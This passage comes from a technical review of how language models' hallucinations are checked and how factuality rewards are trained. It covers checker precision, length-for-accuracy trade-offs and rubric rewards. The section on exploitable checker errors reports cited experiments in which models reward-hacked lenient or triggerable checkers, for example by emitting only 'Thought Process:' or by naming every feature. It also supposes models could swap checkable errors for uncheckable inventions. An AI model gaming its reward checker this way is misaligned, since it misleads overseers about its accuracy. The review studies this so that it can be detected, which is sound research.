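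Let p be the checker's precision, and treat every objection to something other than a real hallucination as a checker error. Correction then removes more errors than it adds if

0.64 × p > 0.20 × (1 − p)

which holds whenever p is above about 0.24. The checker's precision was about twice that, so its corrections helped overall even though half of its objections were wrong.

Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and the checker has a precision of 50% and a recall of 40%. It flags 40 claims, of which 20 are wrong. Rewriting corrects about 13 of the wrong claims and introduces errors into about four of the 20 correct ones, so 41 errors remain. The number of errors falls by only 18% because the checker missed 30 of the original 50.

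Low recall also affects how to read the study's main result. After correction, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained a genuine error that the checker still refuted. Those 32 answers contained 49 wrong claims, down about sixfold from 284 on the first pass. Masimov and colleagues describe the reduction as roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 claims with 32 answers.

Neither figure includes errors that the checker accepted. To estimate how many there were, the physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts. Masimov and colleagues calculated from this review that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. That is about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly one for every four answers. The five errors the physician found were small, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

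If correction left those accepted claims unchanged, the total number of wrong claims fell by about a third, from about 740 to about 500. The confidence interval for this reduction is about 19% to 62%. The reduction would be smaller if rewrites introduced errors that the checker then accepted. The final answers were good mainly because about 95% of the claims in GPT-5.4's first drafts were correct, and the check removed some of the remaining errors.

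### Errors introduced by correction

The checker still refuted 49 genuine errors in the final answers. Correction had introduced 17 of them (35%), and another 26 were original hallucinations that repeated rewriting had failed to fix. The remaining six were version mismatches and other new errors.

Most of the damage began with a wrong verdict from the checker. When the checker refutes a correct claim, the rewriting model is told to correct it. The model may make the claim false, or weaken it until the checker no longer refutes it. Weakening is safer but loses information, and it happened to 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source. Of the 76 claims the checker still refuted in the final answers, 27 had never been wrong.

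RARR's mistakes show two other ways for a correction to go wrong. In one case, the answer correctly said that a police drama had aired on NBC. The search found a page advertising it on MeTV, a channel that shows repeats, and RARR changed the original broadcaster from NBC to MeTV. In another, RARR correctly changed Homer Simpson's fingers from five to four per hand but left the conclusion that he could count to five on one hand, which no longer made sense.

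A second checker can help people find errors that the first one missed. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review 300 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had accepted, and it disputed 11. A physician judged three of those 11 to be wrong, along with two of 89 claims that both models had accepted. A hospital with little time for review could therefore start with the disputed claims, although reading only those would have missed two of the five errors the physician found.

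### Correcting answers about cancer treatment

In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on answers that GPT-4o wrote with access to medical guidelines. GPT-4o split each answer into facts and retrieved seven new passages for each. It rewrote the facts it judged false, up to three times, and then revised the answer. Medically trained reviewers assessed the verdicts and compared the original answers with the revised ones.

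| Question set | Questions | False facts caught (%) | Objections that were right (%) | Answers improved (%) | Answers made worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to develop the method | 50 | 78 | 66 | 20 | 8 |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40 | 46 | 85 | 50 | 7.5 |
| Neurology | 65 | 52 | 86 | 7.7 | 3 |

Outside the development set, the checker missed about half of the false facts, but more answers improved than got worse in every set. Rewriting improved the fact at least 92% of the time when the checker was right to object. When it was wrong to object, rewriting made the fact false in 17% of the tumour-board cases and never in the other sets. The rate was similar in the cardiology audit (20%), which suggests that a wrong objection often does no lasting factual damage.

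The tumour-board result is the most impressive, with 20 answers improved and three made worse. It is less certain than the result on the second set, because one supervised scientist assessed the tumour-board answers, while four physicians independently assessed the second set. The abstract's hallucination detection rate of up to 80% comes from another model, MedGemma 27B, on the development set. GPT-4o detected 50% of hallucinations on that set and 25% in the tumour-board cases.

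Vladika and colleagues also compared their method with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer without a new search. They used a benchmark that scores answers to 135 questions about patient cases against 1,337 predefined criteria. Self-Refine raised GPT-4o's score by 2.9 points, compared with 1.1 for fact-checking. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, fact-checking added 4.4 points and Self-Refine only 0.8. A larger model can probably gain by adding material that its first draft left out, which fact-checking doesn't do because it only examines claims already in the answer.

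Unlike Self-Refine, fact-checking gives the reader a link from each claim to a passage in the guidelines. GPT-4o's first choice of passage was correct for 75% of the claims, and the correct passage was among its top three for 91.9%. A doctor who doubts a dose can usually check it against the linked passage, even when the checker's verdict is wrong.

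## Whether models make fewer errors or only say less

A model can lower its hallucination rate by correcting its wrong claims or by leaving them out. At the extreme, it might reduce each answer to one safe sentence, which would give it the lowest hallucination rate but make its answers the least useful.

### Why short answers pass

If each claim has a 10% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, an all-or-nothing reward passes 12% of answers with 20 claims (0.9²⁰) and 35% of answers with ten. In real answers, errors cluster slightly. Zhao and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, which raises the pass rates to about 15% and 39%, so shorter answers have almost as large an advantage.

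Scoring by the share of supported claims does not remove this advantage, because some claims are more reliable than others. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. The model was running out of facts it could recall reliably, and its precision fell more when it kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several.

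Asking for 100 words instead of 500 therefore cuts the hallucination rate from 9.5% to 5.5%, a relative fall of 42%. Binary RAR achieved a relative fall of 39% on long answers, from a much higher starting rate and with a full training run. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, the shorter biography also contains 79% fewer correct claims. A percentage reduction in hallucination means little unless the number of correct claims is reported too.

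Which claims the model drops also matters. Suppose ten of the 20 claims each have a 2% chance of being false and the other ten each have an 18% chance, so the average is still 10%. The full answer is free of errors 11% of the time. Dropping the ten doubtful claims raises this to 82%, far more than dropping ten at random would. An all-or-nothing reward therefore encourages the model to find its weak claims, not just to write less. But on average the ten doubtful claims include 8.2 true ones and only 1.8 false ones, and the reward has no penalty for losing the true ones.

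### A reward that made models say less

Researchers at Peking University and Xiaomi tested whether models make fewer errors or only say less in *From Refuse to Richness*. Their support-only reward is 1 if a judge model finds every factual sentence supported, and 0 otherwise. This is stricter than Binary RAR's penalty on contradictions. Half of the 4,000 training questions came with a document to check answers against. The other half were open questions from WildChat, for which the judge could rely on its own knowledge.

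To measure what the answers left out, the researchers gave each question a rubric, a checklist of the points that a good answer should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one, and a third model merged the two into a list of at most 25 required and optional points. The coverage score is

coverage = 0.8 × (required points covered / required points)

until the answer covers every required point. After that, optional points can add up to 0.2. If a rubric for the chemist has four required points and two optional ones, an answer with three required points and both optional ones scores 0.6, because the optional points don't count yet.

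The researchers then also used the rubric as a reward, alone and in combination. The table shows Qwen3-4B's averages over four tests of factual writing. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the model's creative writing to a fixed rival's.

| Reward | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage (0 to 1) | Claims per answer | Creative-writing wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.4 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8 |
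| Support only | 41.2 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| Support, detail and judge's preference | 30.8 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 20.6 |
| Support and rubric | 25.8 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 18.0 |
| Support, rubric and judge's preference | 27.3 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2 |
| Rubric only | 9.7 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6 |

The support-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but coverage fell by about a quarter and the creative-writing win rate halved. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, claims per answer fell from 19.4 to about 9, and coverage fell from 0.364 to about 0.2. Adding a reward for detail, adapted from one by Meta, helped Qwen3-4B but made almost no difference to the DeepSeek model.

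About 70% of the fall in Qwen's coverage comes from a single test, biographies written without a document, where coverage dropped from 0.39 to below 0.05 under every reward. That includes the reward for coverage alone, so the penalty on unsupported sentences can't be the main cause.

The clearest evidence that models say less comes from FACTS Grounding, which gives the model the relevant document, so it could report more of it. The last column below works backwards from the observed share of fully supported answers to the error rate per claim, assuming that errors are independent and every answer has the average number of claims.

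| Reward | Claims per answer | Fully supported answers (%) | Coverage (0 to 1) | Implied errors per claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.5 | 43.7 | 0.60 | 8.3 |
| Support only | 4.6 | 81.3 | 0.43 | 4.4 |
| Support, rubric and judge's preference | 15.4 | 58.0 | 0.75 | 3.5 |
| Rubric only | 28.4 | 25.1 | 0.85 | 4.8 |

By this rough estimate, the support-only reward made individual claims more reliable, but about half of its apparent gain came from halving the number of claims. With the rubric and the judge's preference added, the model was at least as accurate per claim while writing more than three times as much. The rubric-only model had the lowest share of fully supported answers of the four, but it still appears to make fewer errors per claim than the original. *From Refuse to Richness* notes that the share of supported claims changed much less during training than the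 share of fully supported answers.

### Paying for coverage

The best compromise in *From Refuse to Richness* was the reward with all three parts:

0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × judge's preference

The version that adds the parts together was the only one to improve on the original model in every comparison, on both Qwen and DeepSeek. The comparisons covered fully supported answers, creative writing and CL-bench, a separate test scored by checklists. Because the parts are added, one unsupported sentence no longer cancels the credit for everything else.

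The weights can still favour a cautious answer over an informative one. Leaving aside the judge's preference, a fully supported answer that covers nothing on the checklist scores 0.5. An answer that covers everything scores 0.4 plus 0.5 times its chance of being fully supported, so that chance must exceed 20% for it to do better. At a 10% error rate per claim, the chance is about 21% for an answer with 15 claims and 12% for one with 20.

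The coverage results are also somewhat biased towards the rubric rewards, because the same procedure produced the rubrics for training and testing. The creative-writing result is more independent, though the judge was another language model and may have favoured longer answers.

Rewarding coverage alone fails in the opposite way. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to cover as many points as possible on checklists for medical questions. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but answers became nearly four times as long. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 3.1% of the time. Adding two general items to every checklist, one for correct claims and one for avoiding padding, barely helped.

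Their remedy, called FORK, scores precision and coverage separately and takes their harmonic mean. A sentence counts towards precision only if a grader model judges it correct and it contributes enough to the checklist to be considered necessary. The sentences that address a checklist item share one unit of credit equally, so three sentences that repeat the same point get a third each and may fall below the threshold.

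FORK reached 32.5% coverage and 53.2% precision, and the judge preferred its answers to the original model's 68.0% of the time. Its answers were still about 45% longer than the original's. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the harmonic mean with a simple average, coverage dropped to 26.2%, because a simple average penalises low coverage less. An answer with perfect precision that covers a fifth of the checklist scores 0.6 on a simple average, the same as an answer with 60% on both measures, but only 0.33 on the harmonic mean.

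FORK's grader judges correctness without retrieving evidence, so these results are more informative about how to combine the two goals than about fact-checking. The judge separately rated the answers as about as factually correct as the original model's and more complete.

A model that is given documents can also look accurate by copying them. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier work on summarisation in which gains in faithfulness often came from copying. It also cites work on search engines that write answers, where more precise citations went with more copying and with answers that users found less useful. Its training method compares individual sentences instead of whole answers, so that it never reinforces copied or empty sentences. Counting words or claims would not detect copying, because a copied answer can be long and full of supported claims.

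### The re-run of Binary RAR

*Only Say What You Know*, from Peking University and Microsoft, compares its own method with Binary RAR on five models. It measures VeriScore, along with its precision and recall, on five sets of questions.

| Model | Precision: original (%) | Binary RAR (%) | Recall: original (%) | Binary RAR (%) | F1: original | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.2 | 60.6 | 59.7 |
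| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 74.8 | 55.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 81.0 | 61.5 | 68.1 |

These results don't fit either worry about the method well. The Qwen3 models changed little. The Llama models improved only by making more supported claims, and their precision did not increase.

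The Llama result is odd because an all-or-nothing reward gives no credit for an extra claim. A reward based on VeriScore, which does give such credit, raised Llama-3.1-8B's recall by almost the same amount, to 80.6%. Much of the increase may come from a training step that both runs shared. The Llama models don't normally reason in writing before they answer, so the researchers first trained them to do so.

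The contrast with the original results is sharpest on biographies. Chen and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, whereas in the re-run it fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. F1 could hide a gain in precision if the model also said less, but here precision itself didn't rise. The re-run checked each claim with GPT-5 and a web search, while Chen and colleagues used two smaller OpenAI models and passages about the person. The untrained model's scores were fairly similar under both methods, so the difference in checking probably doesn't explain why precision rose by 30 points in one study and fell by one in the other.

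A difference in training is more likely. *Only Say What You Know* does not give the prompts, the checker or the strength of the drift penalty, β, for its Binary RAR runs. For their own method, the researchers took questions from ELI5, a collection of Reddit threads in which people ask for simple explanations. If they also used these questions for Binary RAR, retrieved pages may rarely have contradicted an answer, so nearly every answer would have passed and the model would have had little to learn from.

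The choice of β is also easy to get wrong. The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper lists 0.003 for Qwen3-4B but 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, and 0.001 led to very short answers in their ablation. A group that used a much higher value to avoid short answers might see almost no change.

The VeriScore reward also left Qwen3-8B's precision unchanged at 60.3%. Since two such different rewards both had almost no effect, the training was probably too weak or unsuitable, so the re-run is limited evidence against the all-or-nothing rule itself. Researchers who propose a rival method also have less reason to tune the methods they compare it with, and the re-run has no error bars for these scores. Still, the original gains may depend on settings that other groups can't easily reproduce.

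### Marking doubtful steps before answering

The rival method, calibration-aware generation, accepts that a model should say less but tries to control what it leaves out. The model reasons freely, marks each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and bases its answer on the reliable steps. The training examples come from a four-step process:

1. The model reasons about a question and writes an answer.
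2. VeriScore checks the claims in each reasoning step against search results. A step counts as reliable if the share of supported claims reaches a threshold, τ.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, keeping what comes from reliable steps and softening or removing the rest. It may not add anything new.
4. The model learns to imitate the marked reasoning and the rewritten answer.

In an optional second stage, a larger model trained this way corrects a smaller one as it writes. After training, neither stage needs a search, because the model marks its own steps.

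As with TruthRL's credit for abstaining, the best threshold depends on how harmful a wrong statement is. If a true statement is worth u₁ and a false one costs u₂, including a statement with probability p of being true pays off on average when

p > u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

If a false claim does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the confidence threshold for stating a claim should be 0.9. In tests of thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6, those from 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best VeriScores. That range suits a measure that weighs precision and recall equally, but a medical service would probably want a higher threshold.

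On Qwen3-8B, the first stage raised precision from 60.2% to 70.8% and lowered recall from 79.4% to 73.1%. After the second stage, precision was 69.7% and recall 76.8%. Across the three Qwen3 models, answers became 56% to 63% shorter, while the reasoning before them shrank by at most 13%.

The answers became less than half as long but lost little recall, which suggests that the model mostly removed the right material. However, recall doesn't count supported claims beyond a target number, so an answer that drops from twice the target to exactly the target loses half of its supported claims but no recall. The answers may therefore have lost more information than the small drop in recall suggests.

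The researchers also changed some of the marks at random to see whether the model used them. Answers grew longer when they relabelled unreliable steps as reliable and shorter when they did the reverse, so the marks influence what the model includes.

### The defenders' reply

Supporters of factuality training can cite the number of correct claims. The table compares supported and unsupported claims per answer before and after training. Each row comes from a different test, except for two that both use biographies, so the counts can be compared only within a row.

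| Method and model | Test | Supported: before | After | Unsupported: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary RAR, Qwen3-8B | Biographies | 8.8 | 8.6 | 21.2 | 5.0 |
| Meta's reward, Llama-3.1-8B | Six sets of questions | 23.5 | 29.0 | 22.1 | 10.8 |
| FactAlign, Llama-3-8B | Descriptions of many topics | 30.5 | 32.4 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| FAITH, Llama-3.1-8B | Biographies | 12.0 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 0.2 |

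The last two rows come from Amatya and colleagues. FactAlign trains a model on whole answers and on individual sentences, each labelled as desirable or not. Amatya and colleagues tested the model that FactAlign's developers released and found a small but real gain. It made fewer errors and more supported claims in answers of about the same length. When they trained their own smaller version, leaving out part of the original data, they did not reproduce the gain.

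FAITH is an example of the failure critics have in mind. It learns from questions with very short answers, and when Amatya and colleagues rebuilt it, the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. Its 37.4% precision on biographies was still the highest of any method they compared. On another set of questions, its precision was 10.1% when answers with no claims counted as zero and 78.1% when they were left out, so the score depended more on how those answers were treated than on anything the model had learned.

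Binary RAR's figures look quite different from FAITH's. If the model had cut its biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 at random, about four correct claims would have remained, but 8.6 did. Random abstention on short questions would likewise have left correct answers to about 10% of PopQA questions and 36% of GPQA questions, but the actual figures were 18% and 44%. Chen and colleagues also report that accuracy held steady when the model had to guess, so training had not erased the answers it withheld.

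This is good evidence that the model did more than learn to be brief. It became better at recognising doubtful claims, although it did not learn more facts. Meta's results are stronger evidence because the number of supported claims rose, though some of the extra claims may have been true but irrelevant.

Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with each of five methods, not including Binary RAR, tested the results in the same way, and found little of either benefit. Apart from FAITH, whose answers were very short, only Meta's reward brought a significant improvement, raising F1 on biographies by 1.7 points when irrelevant claims were not counted. Their training runs were smaller than the originals, so larger gains remain possible.

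### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would compare the trained and original models at the same length. Researchers could ask both for answers of 100, 200 and 500 words, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, and count the supported and unsupported claims at each length. If the two models were equally precise at every length, training would have done no more than asking for a shorter answer does. Higher precision from the trained model at every length would mean that it chose its claims better or knew more.

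The two models should also answer the same short questions without the option to abstain, which would help show whether one knows more or only chooses better which questions to answer. For long answers, a checklist of important facts, written before anyone sees the answers, would show whether the model had kept those facts or only the safe ones. Amatya and colleagues recommend reporting claim counts and abstention rates alongside scores that ignore irrelevant claims. Training each model several times, with several values of β, would also help, since a single setting can make a method look harmless or useless.

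The 500-word answers would probably be the most informative, because Binary RAR's biographies contain fewer than half as many claims as the original model's, and a user may well ask for more detail. If the model had learned to recognise doubtful claims, it would either remain more precise than the original at 500 words or say that it had nothing reliable to add, whereas if it had learned only to stop early, it would make the old errors again.

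## How often the checker is wrong

Rewarding, blocking or editing text after a check makes sense only if the checker is right often enough. In the cardiology audit, only about half of one checker's objections were right, but that was one model using one set of guidelines. Tests on tens of thousands of human-labelled claims measure accuracy more broadly, and research on training shows which mistakes do the most damage.

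### Where the mistakes come from

The search may miss the passage that would settle a claim, or the evidence may be spread across several passages. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once, by seven days. In the company's policy, one sentence limits the extension to the free trial, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives its length. No single chunk contains all three, so a checker that reads one chunk at a time never finds enough support. Yu and colleagues therefore check each claim against the chunks and then against the full text. On 408 answers, the second pass raised the share of hallucinated answers caught from 65.5% to 71.8%.

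Checkers make more mistakes when they have more to read. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that detectors' F1 scores were 0.09 to 0.23 lower on documents of more than 5,000 characters than on shorter ones. The checker for Binary RAR reads up to eight chunks of 512 tokens, or roughly 16,000 characters. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers and found them biased against answers that paraphrase heavily or draw on distant parts of the source.

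Splitting an answer into claims can change its meaning. If the model writes that a chemist probably studied at Uppsala and the extracted claim drops "probably", the checker judges something the model never wrote. A claim can also keep the model's exact words and be unclear on its own, as with "She won it in 1964", which doesn't identify the woman or the medal.

Checkers make mistakes with numbers, both rejecting supported claims and missing unsupported ones. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) added a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in its source. In the main test, the rule caught only 29 unsupported claims and rejected 107 supported ones, perhaps because a source can express the same quantity in several ways. In an example from *Just Ask Jev* (2026), a judge model overlooked the added words "which killed 224 people", although that figure was not in the source.

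A checker can also confuse claims that the source contradicts with claims that the source doesn't mention. On 2,675 answers, Yu and colleagues' system caught 92.0% of those with any kind of hallucination, but it recognised a contradiction in only 40.9% of the answers that had one. When it reported a contradiction, it was right 62.9% of the time. Detecting a hallucination seems to be much easier than deciding whether the source contradicts the answer, and a contradiction penalty depends on that harder decision.

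### Accuracy on human-labelled claims

The most widely used test is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the checker receives a document and a statement and decides whether the document supports the statement. The test therefore does not cover retrieval, and it does not distinguish claims that the document contradicts from claims that it does not mention.

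Scores are balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches. A checker that accepted every claim in RAGTruth would be right 92% of the time, because most of the claims are supported, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) built *HalluGuard*, a small checker with 4 billion parameters. For each of 86,024 web documents, they generated one claim that the document either supported or didn't. Qwen3-32B and a much smaller model each judged the claims and explained their verdicts, and the researchers trained HalluGuard to prefer the larger model's responses. HalluGuard scored 75.7% on LLM-AggreFact, but 67.6% when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Qwen3-32B, which Chen and colleagues use as their checker, had the best score in the comparison,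 77.6%.

A year later, the best scores were about two points higher. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, queries up to three commercial models and accepts a contradiction only when two of them agree. It scored 79.5%, the same as the best single model on the public leaderboard in November 2026. No leading checker scored much above 60% on ExpertQA, one of the 11 datasets, so that dataset's labels or documents may partly explain the low scores.

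The table shows the average score on LLM-AggreFact, then the results on RAGTruth alone. Reader A is one of the three models inside GauntletScore, used on its own. The last column is the precision of the flags, calculated from the published counts and rates.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact, balanced accuracy (%) | RAGTruth: unsupported claims caught (%) | Supported claims wrongly flagged (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
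|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluGuard | 75.7 | 77.7 | 9.3 | 41 |
| Reader A | 77.9 | 78.9 | 7.3 | 48 |
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 90.8 | 15.1 | 34 |

GauntletScore has the highest balanced accuracy, but its flags are the least precise. It catches more unsupported claims by being stricter, and since RAGTruth has about 12 supported claims for every unsupported one, even a small increase in strictness produces many false alarms. GauntletScore may suit a service that sends flagged claims to a human reviewer, but it would be a poor basis for deleting claims automatically.

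The labels are also incomplete. When annotators went back over 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked hallucinations rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues re-labelled the full test set and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as before. Some of the flags counted as false alarms in the table were therefore probably correct, which would make the checkers more precise than the table suggests. The checkers may also have missed errors that the original annotators missed, so their true recall could be lower.

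Two checkers with the same score can make quite different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a cheap commercial model that returns a verdict and a probability but no text, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 73.8% and Jev 73.3%, a difference well within chance. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted only 14.1%.

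Training often relies on the weaker kind of checker because it is cheaper. GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93 per thousand claims and Jev about $0.05. A training run like the one for Binary RAR produces about 256,000 answers. If each answer contains 20 claims, checking the claims one at a time would cost roughly $46,000 with GPT-6 Astra and $250 with Jev.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a checker wrongly flags only 2% of true claims, and its errors are independent. The chance that a fully correct answer with 20 claims gets through without a flag is

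0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

so an all-or-nothing rule would punish about a third of fully correct answers. To bring that down to 5%, the checker could wrongly flag no more than about one true claim in 400. At HalluGuard's rate on RAGTruth, 9.3%, the rule would punish 86% of them. If the checker's errors cluster in certain answers, it will punish fewer.

How far to trust a single flag depends on how many claims are false to begin with. If f is the share of false claims, r the checker's recall and a the share of true claims it wrongly flags, then

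precision = r × f / (r × f + a × (1 − f))

If 5% of 1,000 claims are false, a checker with HalluGuard's error rates would catch 39 of the 50 false claims and wrongly flag 88 of the 950 true ones, so only 31% of its flags would be right. The table repeats the calculation for other cases, with recall fixed at 77.7%.

| Share of claims that are false (%) | Flags that are right, with 9.3% of true claims flagged (%) | With 2% of true claims flagged (%) |
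|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 67 |
| 20 | 68 | 91 |
| 40 | 85 | 96 |

The same checker is therefore much more useful on a weak model than on a strong one. It also becomes less useful as training succeeds, because the model makes fewer false claims and a growing share of the checker's flags are false alarms. A developer who measures the checker's precision only on the original model's answers will overestimate its precision later in training.

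### Random errors

Training can tolerate some kinds of checker error much better than others. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of imperfect checkers in reinforcement learning, most of them on mathematics and code. They call an error random if it is equally likely for all correct answers, or for all incorrect ones. An error is systematic if its likelihood depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word.

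Suppose a checker wrongly passes a share m of bad answers and wrongly fails a share n of good ones. A good answer then earns 1 − n on average and a bad one earns m. The difference is

J = 1 − m − n

J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss. If the errors are random and J is above 0, good answers still get more reward on average than bad ones, so the model still learns the right thing, but more slowly. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a balanced accuracy of 79.5% corresponds to a J of 0.59.

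Some models can learn from a much weaker signal than that. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were accurate. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, so J alone doesn't predict the outcome.

Random errors can also make the final model worse when training includes a drift penalty. In the formula for the ideal model under Binary RAR, they change the factor exp(1/β) to exp(J/β). In the earlier example, 60% of the original answers contradict the evidence and β is 0.5. Training reduces that share to 17% with a perfect checker, but only to 31% with a J of 0.6. At the β of 0.003 that Chen and colleagues recommend, according to the formula, the errors would barely affect the final model, so the main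 harm would be slower learning.

These J values are for single claims. J is much lower for whole answers when one flagged claim fails the entire answer. At HalluGuard's error rates, a 20-claim answer passes 14% of the time if every claim is true and 3.5% of the time if one is false, so J is about 0.11. If the checker wrongly flagged 2% of true claims instead, J would be 0.52.

Even if the checker misjudges individual claims at random, it wrongly fails longer answers more often. If it flags 2% of true claims, a correct answer with ten claims fails 18% of the time and one with 20 claims fails 33% of the time. Training could therefore teach a model to make fewer claims, even though the model can't control which true claims the checker misjudges. A bias against paraphrase, like the one Godbole and Jia found, could similarly teach a model to copy its sources.

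### Errors a model can exploit

Giving a reward of 1 whenever the checker finds no contradiction is deliberately lenient. If the stored pages don't cover a false claim, or the checker misses a contradiction, the false answer gets the same reward as a correct one, and training makes both kinds of answer more likely. The damage depends mainly on whether the model can learn to produce false claims that go undetected.

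Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker also rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". By the end of training, only 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When such a trigger earned the reward only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it. In another case, certain opening phrases easily fooled a judge model, and 94% of the trained model's outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:".

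*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared lenient and noisy checkers in a setting where the true score could be calculated exactly. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control system had allowed or blocked a request by naming the features that determined the decision. One lenient checker gave full marks if the named features were enough to determine the decision, even if the model had also named irrelevant ones. The model learned to name almost every feature, and by the end of training the checker scored its explanations at 0.94 out of 1, while their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with an exact checker raised the true score to about 0.87.

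Random noise in the checker also harmed the model in that study. When the checker misread each feature 5% of the time, the model still improved to 0.82, but when it misread them 15% of the time, the model ended at 0.68. For the same amount of misranking, lenient checkers did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. A second set of runs confirmed that lenient checkers were worse, but did not confirm the size of the difference. Arunkumar and colleagues advise developers to choose a checker that is too strict over one that is too lenient.

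In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific questions. The checker, which decided which items each answer satisfied, was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Three frontier models then reviewed the checker's decisions. An item marked as satisfied counted as an error only if all three rejected it.

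Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the reviewers on 82.9% of the medical items, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. Among the items each checker newly credited during training, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Both checkers made similar mistakes, such as accepting an answer that satisfied only half of a two-part requirement.

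Even with the strong checker, the medical answers became less accurate. The three reviewers rated them 0.85 points lower for factual correctness on a seven-point scale, and 1.07 points higher for completeness. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded including something, and little penalised errors. This result supports explicitly penalising false statements, provided the checker can find them.

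Neither study tests a reward based on retrieved evidence, and the same tricks may not work with one. Padding, for instance, doesn't increase the reward under Binary RAR. A model might instead replace checkable mistakes with uncheckable ones. For example, it could leave out the chemist's medal, whose date a page might contradict, and invent a detail about her cello.

Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the model didn't switch to uncheckable inventions on a large scale. If it had, it would have kept producing unsupported claims, but its biographies contained far fewer of them after training. The switch might still happen with longer training or a more capable model, and it would not be detectable from the reward alone.

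### The case for judging the whole answer

Defenders of Binary RAR can reply that many of these errors come from checking claims separately. Binary RAR's checker reads the whole answer, so no claim loses its context. It also gives one verdict instead of 20, so the calculation showing that a third of correct answers would be punished doesn't directly apply. Irrelevant search results do little harm, because they don't contradict the answer. In their case studies, Chen and colleagues found that Binary RAR was less sensitive to retrieval and checking errors than the VeriScore reward. Binary RAR also processed answers two to four times as fast.

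A single reading can miss more contradictions, however. When Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge each answer in one pass, it found 27.5% of the answers with a contradiction, compared with 40.9% for the method that split answers into claims. Its precision was also lower, at 42.0% against 62.9%. A checker that finds 27.5% of the answers with a contradiction can have a J of at most 0.275, even if it never fails a good answer.

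Hobbs and Hinson saw a similar pattern in summaries of news articles. Reader A, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21 of the 57 unsupported ones, while GauntletScore caught 33. Many of the extra catches came from reading the summary one sentence at a time, which isolated a single wrong detail. However, GauntletScore also wrongly rejected 5.0% of the supported summaries, compared with 2.6% for Reader A.

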